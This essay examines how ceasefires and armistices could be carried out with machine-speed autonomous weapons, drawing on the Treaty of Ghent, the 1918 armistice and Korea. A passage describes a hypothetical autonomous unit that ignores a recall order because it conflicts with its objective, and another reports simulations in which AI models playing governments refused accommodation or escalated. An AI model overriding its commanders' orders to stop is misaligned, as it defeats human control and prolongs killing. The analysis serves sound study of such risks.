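# Implementing ceasefires and armistices with machine-speed automated forces

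## What has to happen for fighting to stop

Armed forces already use weapons that pick out and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, and their software can act faster than anyone could review or halt it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" He said there are no good answers yet.

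An automated force consists of weapons of this kind and the software that directs them. Machine speed means a pace of action too fast for a person to review or halt each step. It is now found only in a few areas of war, mainly missile defence, where countries have had automatic systems since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects those areas to grow, and thinks fully automated warfare is perhaps 30 or 40 years away. Distance would still slow the fighting. A cyberattack can take down infrastructure in seconds, but he estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of them might last several hours, and a ground invasion would take days at least. So even in a war run largely by software, there would be time for someone to want it stopped.

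Scharre is pessimistic about whether leaders would want that. He thinks that people will have to suffer and die for wars to end, because many wars come down to which side will endure losses for longer, and losing robots may not be enough to make a side stop. The philosopher Lisa Maren Tragbar raises a similar worry on ethical grounds in *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*. She builds on Darrell Moellendorf's theory that a state must end a war once the expected moral costs of continuing far outweigh its aims. She argues that autonomous weapons, even if they make war "cleaner", detach those moral costs from the decision, so the fighting becomes technological attrition and lasts as long as somebody can afford the machines. According to *The Automation of Authority*, Heather Roff holds that even a plainly defensive war is disproportionate if a state knowingly plans to use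 lethal autonomous weapons in it, partly because of how they would affect the prospects of ending it.

After a government decides to stop fighting, it still has to get orders to its forces over radio links and deal with weapons already in the air. This can go wrong even when both governments sincerely want peace.

### What an armistice requires

A ceasefire is an agreement or order to stop fighting. It is often temporary and need not settle the dispute. An armistice is a formal agreement between the parties at war to suspend military operations, though the legal state of war may continue. A peace treaty ends the state of war and sets the terms for relations between the parties afterwards. Decades after the Korean armistice of July 1953, the two sides still had no peace treaty.

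Articles 36 to 41 of the Hague Regulations, the annex to *Laws and Customs of War on Land (Hague, IV)* (1907), cover armistices. Under Article 36, an armistice suspends operations by mutual agreement. If the parties have set no end date, either may resume operations at any time, provided it warns the enemy within the agreed period. Article 37 allows for a general armistice, which covers the warring states' forces everywhere, or a local one, which covers only certain units within a fixed radius. Article 39 leaves the parties to decide what contact the armies and the local inhabitants may have.

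Article 38, the most important for the mechanics, requires the parties to notify the competent authorities and the troops of the armistice officially and in good time. Hostilities then stop either immediately after the notification or on the date the parties have fixed. If each unit stops when it is notified, units stop at different times, and a battalion that has put down its weapons may come under fire from one that has not yet heard. A fixed hour gives the order time to reach the troops, but fighting continues until then, even though everyone in command already knows it is pointless.

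Articles 40 and 41 cover violations of an armistice. A serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. If private persons violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. The injured side's rights therefore depend on whether a late shot was the act of the other party or of private persons, and it may have to judge that in minutes, from very little evidence.

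An autonomous weapon that attacks an hour after the deadline fits this scheme badly. No private person acted, and there may be nobody to punish. The weapon belongs to a state's armed forces, which suggests that Article 40 applies, but the state may have done everything it could to call off the attack. Its rival can treat the attack as an accident and ask for compensation if it wants the armistice to survive, or call it a serious violation if it doubts the state's good faith. The 1907 text gives little guidance on how to decide.

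### Time to silence

The time to silence is the time from agreement to the last shot by any unit. First, negotiators report to their capitals, leaders approve, and headquarters draft an order that subordinates can follow. The order then has to reach each unit with proof that it is genuine. Any sensible force, human or automated, needs that proof, because a forged order to cease fire would be a very easy way to disarm an enemy. Once the unit accepts the order, it has to hold its fire, switch off a weapon or recall a drone. The last stage is residual fire, which means attacks by weapons that were released before the order arrived and that nobody can recall.

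Written out for a force of many units, with $i$ standing for any one of them:

$$T = t_{\text{issue}} + \max_i \left( t_{\text{reach},i} + t_{\text{act},i} + t_{\text{residual},i} \right)$$

Here $t_{\text{reach}}$ includes the time spent on convincing. The important symbol is the maximum. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones, and 999 of them stop attacking five seconds after headquarters send the order. The last one, behind a hill with a jammed radio, goes on attacking for six hours, and the people it attacks have no ceasefire during that time. The average drone stops in under 27 seconds, but the time to silence is still six hours, plus the time it took to issue the order. Faster software in the other 999 would not shorten it.

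The larger the force, the harder it is to get the order to every drone. Suppose that each drone independently has one chance in a thousand of missing it. In a force of 1,000, the chance that every drone receives the order is about 37 percent. With 10,000, Scharre's round figure for the number of drones flying over the front in Ukraine, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 22,000, and on average ten drones keep fighting. Real failures would be clustered rather than independent, because jamming can cut off a whole sector at once. But both sides should still expect some drones in a force of that size to keep fighting after the order.

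Automation shortens only some of the steps between deciding on a ceasefire and the end of firing. It can cut the time a unit takes to act on the order to almost nothing, and good data links can do the same for delivery. But automation does little to speed up drafting the order, which people do, and it can't shorten the flight of a missile already launched. If a battery fires a missile with a 20-minute flight one second before the order arrives, and the missile can't be aborted, it will land almost 20 minutes after the order, however good the radios are.

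### Where the order has to go

How a force stops attacking depends on how much of the decision to attack is still made by people. Where a person must approve each attack, the order to stop goes to that person, who can carry it out by withholding approval. Most drones in use today still work this way. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report from November, described the AI-assisted weapons that have hit targets in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control.

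Past that point, a weapon is what lawyers and diplomats call an autonomous weapon system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines this as a system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. It strikes when sensor readings match a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when.

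Most systems of this kind work under the supervision of a person who can step in. The ICRC's examples are the close-in guns and missiles that defend against incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that do the same for vehicles. Their operators can cancel or suspend an attack, so a supervisor can stop one of these systems quickly by switching off its automatic mode. It is less clear whether the supervisor should, because these are defences, and a crew that only half trusts a new ceasefire will want to keep them on. But leaving them on is also risky. In 2003, as Scharre recalled, the Patriot air-defence system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents, and during a truce a similar mistake could bring down an aircraft that the other side had sent up in good faith.

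A ceasefire order may have no way to reach a weapon that operates without human involvement after launch. The clearest recent example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that it had no antenna for human piloting (*U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*, 2026). Mines are a much older example. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and they stay dangerous after their owner signs a ceasefire. A weapon without a receiver stops when it has hit something, when its power runs out, or when it reaches a limit its makers or users set beforehand.

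For that reason the ICRC wants a new treaty to limit how long any autonomous weapon may operate, and to require timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation. A time limit would cap the time to silence even for a unit that no message can reach. No such treaty is close. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement that hosts these talks, ended a review conference on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. They did not agree to make it binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, and the United States, Russia and Israel had signalled beforehand that they would oppose binding rules.

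### Would machines stop better than soldiers, or worse?

There is a respectable case that automated forces could observe a ceasefire better than soldiers do. A soldier hears of one from a tired officer, may not believe it, and may have lost a friend that morning. Commanders can send thousands of machines the same digital order at once, with a cryptographic signature to prove where it came from. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that engineers could build military robots without the anger and fear that cloud soldiers' judgment, and that such robots could record and report violations. Those records would help each side judge whether the other meant to fire a shot after the ceasefire began.

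A ceasefire also depends on what the enemy can verify. *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (Laurie Blank, Eric Talbot Jensen, Daphné Richemond-Barak and Larry Lewis, Lieber Institute, 2021) proposes shared tamper-resistant records (blockchains) so that warring parties can verify each other's messages, and a drone over a contested area to film any incident after a ceasefire. It covers communication and monitoring, not weapons that halt on command. Applying its proposals to such weapons means assuming that the same links and records would work inside an attacking force, under jamming, with an enemy trying to corrupt them.

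Pessimists start from the fact that ceasefires are often confusing on the ground. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. The soldiers may not be sure what that means, but they can work out something sensible. He is not confident that AI systems would grasp the consequences in the same way. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons may not be able to distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. When a truce begins, many armed people will behave in ways that don't neatly fit any of those descriptions.

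The order to stop might also conflict with the weapon's existing instructions. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical unit whose objective is to defend at all costs. When commanders recall it, the system treats the recall as contrary to its objective and carries on. A conventional off switch that cuts the firing circuit would not have this problem, but it becomes a serious possibility if the software that pursues the objective also interprets the orders.

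Simulated crises in which AI models played governments offer some evidence that goals matter, though this role is very different from controlling a drone's fire. In simulations by Kenneth Payne, described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, none of the three models ever chose accommodation or surrender. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by contrast, the AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and used nuclear weapons only after the experimenters told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which feature of the set-up made the difference.

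Two automated forces could also set each other off. One side's late shot triggers the other's automatic reply, the first side's sensors register that reply as a new attack, and fighting resumes before either headquarters notices. Scharre calls the general danger a "flash war", after the flash crashes of financial markets, and adds that exchanges can halt trading, while war has no accepted way to call a timeout. Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describe a mild version in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but is little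 evidence of how often it would.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to. The optimists are mostly thinking of a machine that is in contact and has received a clear order, and the pessimists of one that is cut off or facing something its designers did not foresee. A large force would contain both, and the fighting lasts until the slowest unit stops. The units of an automated army could therefore easily stop faster on average than those of any human army, while the army as a whole still took longer to stop firing.

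Armies have had to stop on command for centuries, mostly without computers, and their record is a better guide than speculation. Four questions bring out what matters in any one case:

1. When did the order arrive? The hour of signature counts for less than the hour at which the last unit had the order and believed it.
2. What kept firing? It may have been a unit out of contact, a missile in flight, a mine, or someone who had the order and ignored it.
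3. How did the other side know? Somebody has to watch what the forces do, which is monitoring, and then judge whether a party has done what it agreed to do, which is verification.
4. What happened when something went wrong? A shot after the deadline can end in an apology and compensation, or it can restart the war.

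## The Treaty of Ghent and the Battle of New Orleans, 1814–1815

British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent, in present-day Belgium, on 24 December 1814. Their countries had been at war since 1812, in North America and at sea, and no message could cross an ocean faster than a sailing ship. Fifteen days after the signing, the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans. The last naval action of the war took place near Java on 30 June 1815. The negotiators had expected news of the peace to travel slowly and allowed for this in the treaty.

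### The battle and the news

Sir Edward Pakenham, the British commander, attacked the American line outside New Orleans early on 8 January 1815. The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011) puts his force at about 5,400 men. Andrew Jackson had some 4,000, in a strong position behind 650 yards of open ground. Pakenham died in the attack, which the British abandoned after about two hours. The American Battlefield Trust estimates British casualties at 2,034 (285 killed, 1,265 wounded, 484 missing or captured) and American casualties at 71 (13 killed, 39 wounded, 19 missing or captured). The Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives the same British total but 62 American casualties. The British then attacked a fort near the mouth of the Mississippi for another week or so, and withdrew from New Orleans on 18 January.

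The treaty reached New York aboard the British sloop *Favorite* on the evening of 11 February, 49 days after it was signed and 34 days after the battle. Hunter Miller's official edition of the text, *The Treaty of Ghent* (1931), gives the dates that followed. The treaty reached Washington on 14 February, President Madison submitted it to the Senate on the 15th, the Senate consented on the 16th, and Madison ratified it on the 17th. At eleven that night James Monroe, the acting Secretary of State, exchanged ratified copies with Anthony Baker, a British diplomat who had crossed on the *Favorite*. Britain had already ratified on 31 December. So 55 days passed between signature and ratification by both sides. The American government used only the last three, and nearly all the rest were spent getting the document to Washington.

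### A battle before the peace

The Battle of New Orleans was fought on 8 January, after the Treaty of Ghent was signed but 40 days before the peace took effect. Under Article 1, hostilities by land and sea were to cease as soon as both parties had ratified the treaty, and by 8 January only Britain had done so. Neither army therefore broke the treaty by fighting. Many accounts wrongly say that the war was already over. The introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* places the American victory "after the official peace", and *Battle of New Orleans* (Kimball and Adler, 2023) also dates the battle after the war's formal conclusion.

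Newspaper readers in London could have known this at the time. Varsity Tutors' *The United States Ratification of the Treaty of Ghent* quotes an article that noted with some satisfaction that hostilities would continue until ratification. *The Times* strongly doubted that the United States would ratify at all.

Even if a fast ship had brought Pakenham news of the signing, his orders would have required him to keep fighting. Lord Bathurst, the British Secretary of State for War and the Colonies, had written to him secretly on 24 October 1814, two months before the negotiators signed. The letter, reproduced in The War of 1812 Magazine, warned Pakenham that he might hear of a signed treaty in the middle of operations and that the Americans might then refuse to ratify it. He was to keep fighting until a duly authorised person brought him official information that the president had ratified the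 treaty. Until then, he was to take any chance of a major success but not risk serious losses for a small advantage. Jackson was cautious too, and according to Kimball and Adler, he kept New Orleans under martial law until formal recognition of the treaty.

Slow ships still had a lot to do with the deaths at New Orleans, but less directly than the usual story suggests. If the text had reached Washington in a day and the Americans had taken the same three days over it, both governments would have ratified by 31 December. With equally fast messages to Louisiana, Pakenham would have had his official information a week before he attacked. In the formula for the time to silence, the delay at New Orleans was in $t_{\text{issue}}$, the time it takes to produce a valid order, because no valid order to stop existed on 8 January.

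Britain would probably not have kept the city if Pakenham had taken it. Article 1 also required each side to restore any place it took from the other after the signature, except a few disputed islands. One British aim in the campaign was to challenge the legality of the Louisiana Purchase, by which the United States had acquired the territory, so Britain might have argued that New Orleans was never properly American. But Bathurst seems to have expected to give it back. He told Pakenham that the inhabitants were unlikely to help the British, because a peace might oblige them to submit to the United States again.

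### Deadlines by distance

Article 2 required both governments to send out orders to cease hostilities immediately after ratification. At sea, some captains would go on capturing enemy ships for weeks because they could not know about the peace. The negotiators therefore divided the world's waters into zones and set a deadline for each, in days after ratification. Each side had to return any ship it captured after the zone's deadline, along with the cargo. Counting from 17 February, when the United States ratified, the schedule in the National Archives text gives the following deadlines.

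| Waters | Days after ratification | Deadline in 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Coast of North America from 23° to 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| The rest of the Atlantic north of the Equator, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| The Atlantic from the Equator south to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
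| Everywhere else south of the Equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Everywhere else in the world | 120 | 17 June |

The deadlines were later for places farther from Washington, where the second ratification would take place. The English Channel is close to Ghent, yet it got 30 days while the American coast got 12, because word of the American decision had to travel back across the Atlantic. Twelve days left little time for the news to spread along such a long coast. According to Varsity Tutors, the *Boston Gazette* announced the peace on 16 February, five days after the New York newspaper from which it took the report.

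The two governments could settle a claim under the schedule from the date and position of the capture, without working out what the captain knew or intended. If an American captain took a British ship in the Gulf of Mexico on 10 March, the treaty gave the owners no claim to its return. If he took it on 25 March, he had to return it, even if he had not heard of the peace and had acted in good faith.

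Nobody monitored the ceasefire while it was taking effect. Each side found out about late captures when ships failed to arrive or released crews reached port. But the navies of the time had courts that ruled on captures. In a further letter on 26 October, Bathurst asked Pakenham to have his forces bring their prizes before the High Court of Admiralty where they could. Restitution also removed a motive for fighting on, since crews shared in the value of what they captured and a capture after the deadline earned them nothing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i*, the crew of the American sloop *Peacock* received a good deal of prize money for a British brig in 1814.

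The negotiators also took precautions against losing the treaty on its way to America. In a letter of 25 December that *The Treaty of Ghent* quotes, the Americans explained that the British had agreed to sign three copies in case one met with an accident. Two crossed separately, one reaching New York and the other Annapolis two days later. For the same reason, the periods in Article 2 ran from ratification by both sides rather than from the exchange of ratified copies. If the ship carrying the British ratification had sunk, the Americans could still have ratified another copy of the treaty, and the periods would have begun. The British insisted that ratification be "without alteration", so that the Senate could not begin the peace by accepting only part of the treaty.

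Britain also sent Baker with authority to announce the peace on the spot. According to a newspaper report in the same edition, he was to inform the British fleets and armies in the region as soon as the Americans had approved the treaty. He did not have to request orders from London first, which would have added two more Atlantic crossings.

Article 11 gave the governments up to four months to exchange ratifications, and the longest period in Article 2 was 120 days. Captains could therefore keep prizes taken up to about eight months after the signature. The 1918 armistice instead took effect at a single fixed hour.

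### *Peacock* and *Nautilus*

The *Peacock* left New York on 23 January 1815, 19 days before the treaty arrived there. Its captain, Lewis Warrington, had orders to attack British trade in the Indian Ocean. He separated from the ships sailing with him and rounded the Cape of Good Hope, and from then on his government had no practical way to reach him. He captured and burned British merchant ships on the way, including the *Union*.

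On 30 June Warrington met the *Nautilus*, a small armed brig of the East India Company, in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. The strait is south of the Equator and outside the Atlantic, so the treaty's 90-day limit applied. That limit had expired 43 days earlier, on 18 May, and even the longest limit in the treaty had expired 13 days before they met.

The USS Constitution Museum's *A Parting Shot* (2015) describes the encounter. The *Nautilus* had just received official confirmation of the peace. The *Peacock* was flying British colours, so the *Nautilus*'s commander, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, saw no danger and sent a boat across with the news. Warrington's crew took the men in it prisoner. They told him that President Madison's own proclamation confirmed the peace. Warrington hesitated, then ordered Boyce to haul down his flag, and opened fire when Boyce refused. The broadsides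 killed or wounded 15 people. A shot smashed Boyce's knee, and he lost the leg. After the *Nautilus* surrendered, Warrington satisfied himself that the peace was real and returned the brig the next day.

Historians disagree about his motives. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he suspected a trick, while the museum thinks he wanted a fight and acted to get one. A court of inquiry in Boston cleared him of all blame a year later. Suspicion was reasonable on its face, since he had just deceived the *Nautilus* with a false flag, and the only people telling him the war was over would escape capture if he believed them.

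Pakenham's government had promised him an authorised messenger. Warrington had no such messenger within thousands of miles, and no reliable way to tell a genuine proclamation from a forged one. A modern unit that already holds the right key could verify a cryptographically signed order no matter who delivered it, even the enemy. This would help a ship or drone that has lost contact with its own side but can still receive messages from others.

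The time to silence in this war, from the signing of the treaty to the broadsides in the Sunda Strait, was 188 days. Ratification took the first 55, and during the other 133 the news did not reach Warrington in a form he would accept. Most British and American forces had stopped fighting long before then.

### Known delays and reversible damage

To write a schedule like Article 2, the negotiators had to know roughly how long news could take to reach each part of the world. They had plenty of experience to draw on, because merchants and navies had sailed these routes for generations. But their figures were for news reaching a stretch of water, and a warship that kept away from ports and ran from stronger enemies could go without the news for much longer. By 30 June the news had reached Java, and one of the two ships in the strait had received it. The official confirmation was so recent, though,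 that 90 days may have been too short for the news to reach the region, as well as the other ship.

A similar schedule for automated weapons would need a maximum delay for each type. A drone's battery or fuel sets that maximum, and its engineers can state it more confidently than anyone in 1814 could state the length of a voyage. A mine with no timer may have no maximum delay.

The other assumption was that a captor could undo what he had done. This was often true at sea in 1815, because a captured ship was valuable and captains usually had good reason to keep it afloat. It was less true of Warrington, who had burned some of his prizes. After insurers in Calcutta asked for compensation, Congress agreed in 1820 to pay £12,000 for the *Union* and £3,000 for another ship he had destroyed. Money could replace a ship and its cargo, but Article 2 covered only "vessels and effects" and offered nothing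 to the wounded or the families of the dead. Boyce got his brig back within a day, but his pension came from his own employer.

The treaty's remedy would suit most automated weapons poorly, because they destroy their targets and rarely capture them. A government could still promise in advance to pay for any damage its weapons do after a deadline, whether or not it intended the attack. That might keep an accident from ending a ceasefire, if the other side believed it was an accident and the deaths were few enough for money to settle the matter.

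## The last hours before the armistice of 11 November 1918

The armistice of 11 November 1918 ended the fighting between Germany and the Allies on the Western Front. It set a single ceasefire time for the whole front, unlike the Treaty of Ghent, which staggered its deadlines by distance. Armies now had radio and field telephones, and headquarters reached nearly every unit within a few hours, as they could expect to. Even so, the two sides suffered about 11,000 casualties on the last day, many of them in units whose commanders already knew when the fighting would end.

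### From the signature to the front line

A German delegation led by the politician Matthias Erzberger crossed the French lines on the evening of 7 November to ask for terms. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander-in-chief, gave them 72 hours to accept the Allied terms. Erzberger begged him to stop the fighting while the German government considered them, but Foch refused. In a HistoryNet article based on his book about the armistice, the historian Joseph Persico puts deaths on the Western Front at an average of 2,250 a day and thinks an immediate halt would probably have saved about 6,600 lives. If so, the decision to keep fighting during the talks led to more deaths than anything commanders did on the last morning.

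Foch recalls in *11 November as narrated by Marshal Foch* that the delegates agreed on the final text at 5:05 a.m. To save time, they had only the last page typed. They signed it at 5:10 and took 5:00 as the official time of signature. The first clause, in the Census Bureau's *Conditions of the Armistice Concluded With Germany*, ended hostilities on land and in the air six hours after the signature. Foch's headquarters immediately sent an order along the whole front by radio and telephoned it to the chief commanders. The order set the end of hostilities at 11:00, French time. Troops were not to go beyond the line they had reached by then, were to record that line precisely, and were to have no communication with the enemy until further instructions arrived.

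The order moved quickly at first. General John Pershing, the American commander, said he heard at 6:00 that the armistice had been signed. A wireless signal from the 2nd Australian Division repeating Foch's order, now held by the Australian War Memorial, is timed 6:35. House's cable from Paris, *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State* (1918), reached Washington with the news at 7:25 French time. A Canadian brigade's order to one of its battalions, in The Regimental Rogue's *Appendix 4* (1918), is timed 7:35. According to *End of the Fighting*, a press report from that week in Papers Past, the order went out at 7:36 and the whole front knew of it within an hour.

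That last claim was too optimistic. A runner brought the news to the American 157th Brigade at 10:44, five and a half hours after the armistice was signed and 16 minutes before it took effect. Officials in Washington had known for more than three hours.

The signed papers travelled even more slowly. A German captain took off for his headquarters with the documents and the map at 12:30, an hour and a half after the guns had stopped. So the German army, too, had ceased fire on the basis of shorter messages.

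### Counting the casualties

Persico estimates that there were 10,944 casualties on all sides at the end of the war, including 2,738 deaths. Later accounts disagree about which hours this estimate covers. *The horrible absurd end of the war to end all wars* (Rodricks, 2021) assigns all the casualties to the nearly six hours between the signing of the armistice and 11:00, while a US First Army newsletter on DVIDS gives the same numbers for the whole last day. The newsletter is probably right, because Persico worked from the American army's count, which started at midnight. Some of these men therefore became casualties before the armistice was signed. US marines, for example, were already crossing the Meuse under machine-gun fire at about 4:00.

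The exact figure is unreliable. Persico's HistoryNet article gives losses of about 3,560 American, 2,400 British Empire, 1,170 French and 4,120 German, a total of 11,250. The American army assigned a hundred clerks to count its own losses, and they arrived at 268 killed and 2,769 seriously wounded. But their count left out the divisions fighting alongside the British and French, and the official tally for the 28th Division showed nobody killed that day, while one of that division's brigade commanders reported 191 killed and wounded. Persico raised the American total to allow for such gaps. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 023* gives higher numbers for a shorter period, with more than 3,000 killed and 8,000 wounded after the armistice was signed. All of these figures put the deaths above the average for a full day on that front, though the fighting stopped before noon.

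### Why the fighting went on

Some units attacked because they had not heard about the armistice. The 313th Infantry Regiment, part of the 157th Brigade, advanced through fog at 9:30 a.m., more than four hours after it was signed, and German artillery opened fire on the regiment. Earlier news might not have helped much, because when a runner finally brought word to the brigade, its commander, William Nicholson, ordered that there be "absolutely no let-up until 11:00 a.m."

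Private Henry Gunther of the 313th died at 10:59, and the army recorded him as the last American killed in the war. Two German machine-gun squads at a roadblock had stopped firing, expecting the Americans to stop too. Gunther got up and ran at them. His sergeant shouted at him to stop and the Germans waved him back, but he kept coming, and they fired a burst that killed him.

The sources disagree on what Gunther's regiment knew. According to the DVIDS newsletter, the regiment learned at 10:30 that the war would end at 11:00 and that there would be no further fighting. In Persico's account, the news reached the brigade only at 10:44, with no instruction to stop early. Either way, Gunther probably did not act out of ignorance. He had lost his sergeant's rank after an army censor read a letter in which he complained about conditions, and his comrades told a reporter that he was obsessed with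 making good.

Other men died because commanders who knew about the deadline had no order to stop attacking before it. Pershing's message to his subordinates gave the hour but no instructions for the time before it. William Wright, who commanded the 89th Division, sent a brigade to take the town of Stenay, on the grounds that his men had gone a long time without proper bathing facilities and the town probably had some. A single howitzer shell killed twenty Americans on the way. The division suffered 365 casualties in the final hours, including 61 dead. The armistice obliged the Germans to leave France within 15 days, so Wright's men could soon have entered Stenay without fighting.

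When one of his brigade commanders asked to attack to straighten a dent in the line, William Haan of the 32nd Division replied that he would not throw away lives to tidy up a map. His division started no attacks and lost men only to artillery. A regimental commander in the 81st Division told his men to take cover, but his superiors overruled him and sent the troops forward with 40 minutes left. That division reported 461 casualties that morning, including 66 dead.

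At 10:57:30 a US Navy railway gun fired a 14-inch shell at a target more than 20 miles away. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the crew timed it to land seconds before 11:00. This complied with the armistice because the crew had allowed for the shell's flight time, so their fire would be over when the ceasefire began. Elsewhere, a British soldier quoted by the World History Encyclopedia remembered about one shell an hour that morning, one of which killed a sergeant who had been at the front since 1915.

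### What the commanders told Congress

Bereaved families wrote to their representatives, and the House of Representatives set up a subcommittee to investigate. Its chairman, Royal Johnson, had served in the 313th. Its counsel asked every senior American commander who had led troops on the Western Front when he had heard that the armistice had been signed, and what orders he had before and after hearing. The counsel also asked whether each commander's troops had fought on until or after 11:00 and, if so, why and with what casualties.

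Pershing had already answered in a letter to a congressman that he had followed Foch's order of 9 November to keep up the pressure until the ceasefire took effect. *Ferdinand Foch's Telegram to Allied Commanders-in-Chief, 9 November 1918* is vaguer. It appeals to the commanders' energy and initiative to make their results decisive, and it does not mention an armistice. Pershing also pointed out that nobody could have been sure the Germans were sincere. That was a serious argument on 9 November, when a pause might have given a beaten army time to regroup.

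Fox Conner, Pershing's chief of operations, likewise told the press that the Allies were putting their armies in the best possible position in case Germany failed to sign, according to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers. But Germany had signed by 5:10 a.m. on the 11th. Before the subcommittee, Conner conceded that an order to stop as soon as possible would not have endangered the American forces, and that Pershing had left the choice to individual commanders. He still did not think Pershing should have given such an order. Hunter Liggett, who had commanded the First Army, said that the man on the spot had to judge, and added that he would not have called off an attack if he had been a division commander.

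John Sherburne, a former artillery commander in the 92nd Division, explained why so few commanders halted their attacks. He and his operations officer had telephoned the division, corps and army headquarters to ask whether they could cancel that morning's attack, and each told them that the order stood. Sherburne testified that commanders were terrified of the general staff, which judged divisions by the ground they gained, and that he would rather have died than be demoted.

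Johnson's draft report found "needless slaughter". The subcommittee's Democratic member objected that this defamed the army's leaders, and Johnson removed the finding in March 1920.

### Time to spread the order, and time to attack

The interval before a ceasefire gives the order time to reach the troops, but it also lets every commander know how long he has left. Foch's order strengthened the temptation to take ground in that time, because troops had to record the line they held at 11:00. The Germans were about to leave that ground, so a better position would have mattered only if the armistice collapsed, and Sherburne's testimony suggests that reputations mattered more. Ammunition could also give an army a reason to keep fighting until the deadline. Germany had to surrender 5,000 artillery pieces, and an army about to lose its guns has no reason to save shells for them, though by then the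 Germans were mostly fighting rear-guard actions as they retreated.

Oscar Bland, a member of the subcommittee, suggested to Conner that the order should have told troops to stop fighting as soon as practicable, and by 11:00 at the latest. Units would then have stopped attacking at different times, but each could have kept defending itself until 11:00, when everyone was supposed to know about the armistice. This would have kept the main benefit of the six-hour delay and removed most of the harm.

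The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 left a longer interval between signing and ceasefire. Paragraph 12, in the text published by the USC US-China Institute, required the commanders to order and enforce a complete end to hostilities 12 hours after the signing. The generals at Panmunjom finished signing at 10:12 a.m. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, artillery and mortars kept firing, United Nations Command aircraft attacked North Korean targets, and the US Navy shelled the coast. The fighting stopped at 10 p.m., the hour Kim Il Sung and the Chinese commander Peng Dehuai set in their order to their troops, published by the Wilson Center. Radios had improved since 1918, so the time needed to reach the troops probably does not explain why the interval was twice as long.

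The big ground attack in Korea came before the last hours. ARSOF History records that six Chinese divisions attacked from 13 to 20 July, and that United Nations forces fell back about eight miles before recovering some high ground. Territory mattered more in Korea than in 1918, because each side was to withdraw only two kilometres from the ceasefire line. American intelligence officers also worried about the last hours. A report reproduced in The History Reader's *July 27, 1953* noted bombers gathering near the border and suggested that the North Korean air force might be preparing to enter Korea just before the armistice took effect.

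### The force that heard late

In November 1918 a German force under Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck was marching through Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, with no direct contact with Berlin. *November 1918 in East Africa* (Fecitt 2009) describes a British bayonet charge against it on 12 November, so the news had presumably not reached the British troops there either. On 13 November a German advance party fired on a rubber factory, and a farmer fired back from the roof. Fighting in the war as a whole therefore continued for at least two days after the armistice was signed, compared with just under six hours on the Western Front.

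The Germans learned of the armistice when they captured a British motorcyclist carrying a dispatch about it to British troops, and the British also passed them the news under a white flag. Lettow-Vorbeck believed it. Unlike Warrington in 1815, he had more than the enemy's word to go on, because the captured dispatch was meant for the enemy's own troops.

The National Army Museum dates the end of the fighting to 14 November, while Fecitt writes that Lettow-Vorbeck accepted the news of the armistice on the 16th. The British government, in an answer dated the 15th, could say only that it had taken measures to tell him the terms (Hansard, 1918). His troops laid down their arms on 25 November.

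### What faster communication would have changed

Instant communication would have ended the fighting in Northern Rhodesia on 11 November, if both sides had believed the message. The 313th would also have learned of the armistice long before its attack at 9:30. But instant communication alone would not have saved the British sergeant or the men of the 81st Division, whose superiors sent them forward with 40 minutes left, and it would have made no difference to Gunther.

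The larger benefit of faster transmission would have been a shorter interval between the signing and the ceasefire. Foch needed most of the six hours to get the order to his slowest units. With a three-hour interval, the 157th Brigade would have kept fighting for more than two and a half hours after the ceasefire began. But the 2nd Australian Division had the order by 6:35, so it could have spent almost four and a half hours attacking an enemy it knew was about to stop. If an order reaches every unit within seconds, neither side needs to allow that much time.

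For an automated force, the length of the interval before the deadline matters far more than it did in 1918. Suppose one side has 10,000 attack drones and can launch 2,000 an hour. With six hours' notice it can launch all of them before the deadline, and it has a strong reason to do so if the agreement will make it store or surrender the rest. With ten minutes' notice it can launch about 330. The agreement would have to state whether the deadline applies to launches or to impacts. The naval gunners assumed it applied to impacts and fired their last shell early enough to land in time. If the deadline covered only launches, a drone with a two-hour flight could leave one minute before the ceasefire and hit its target almost two hours into it.

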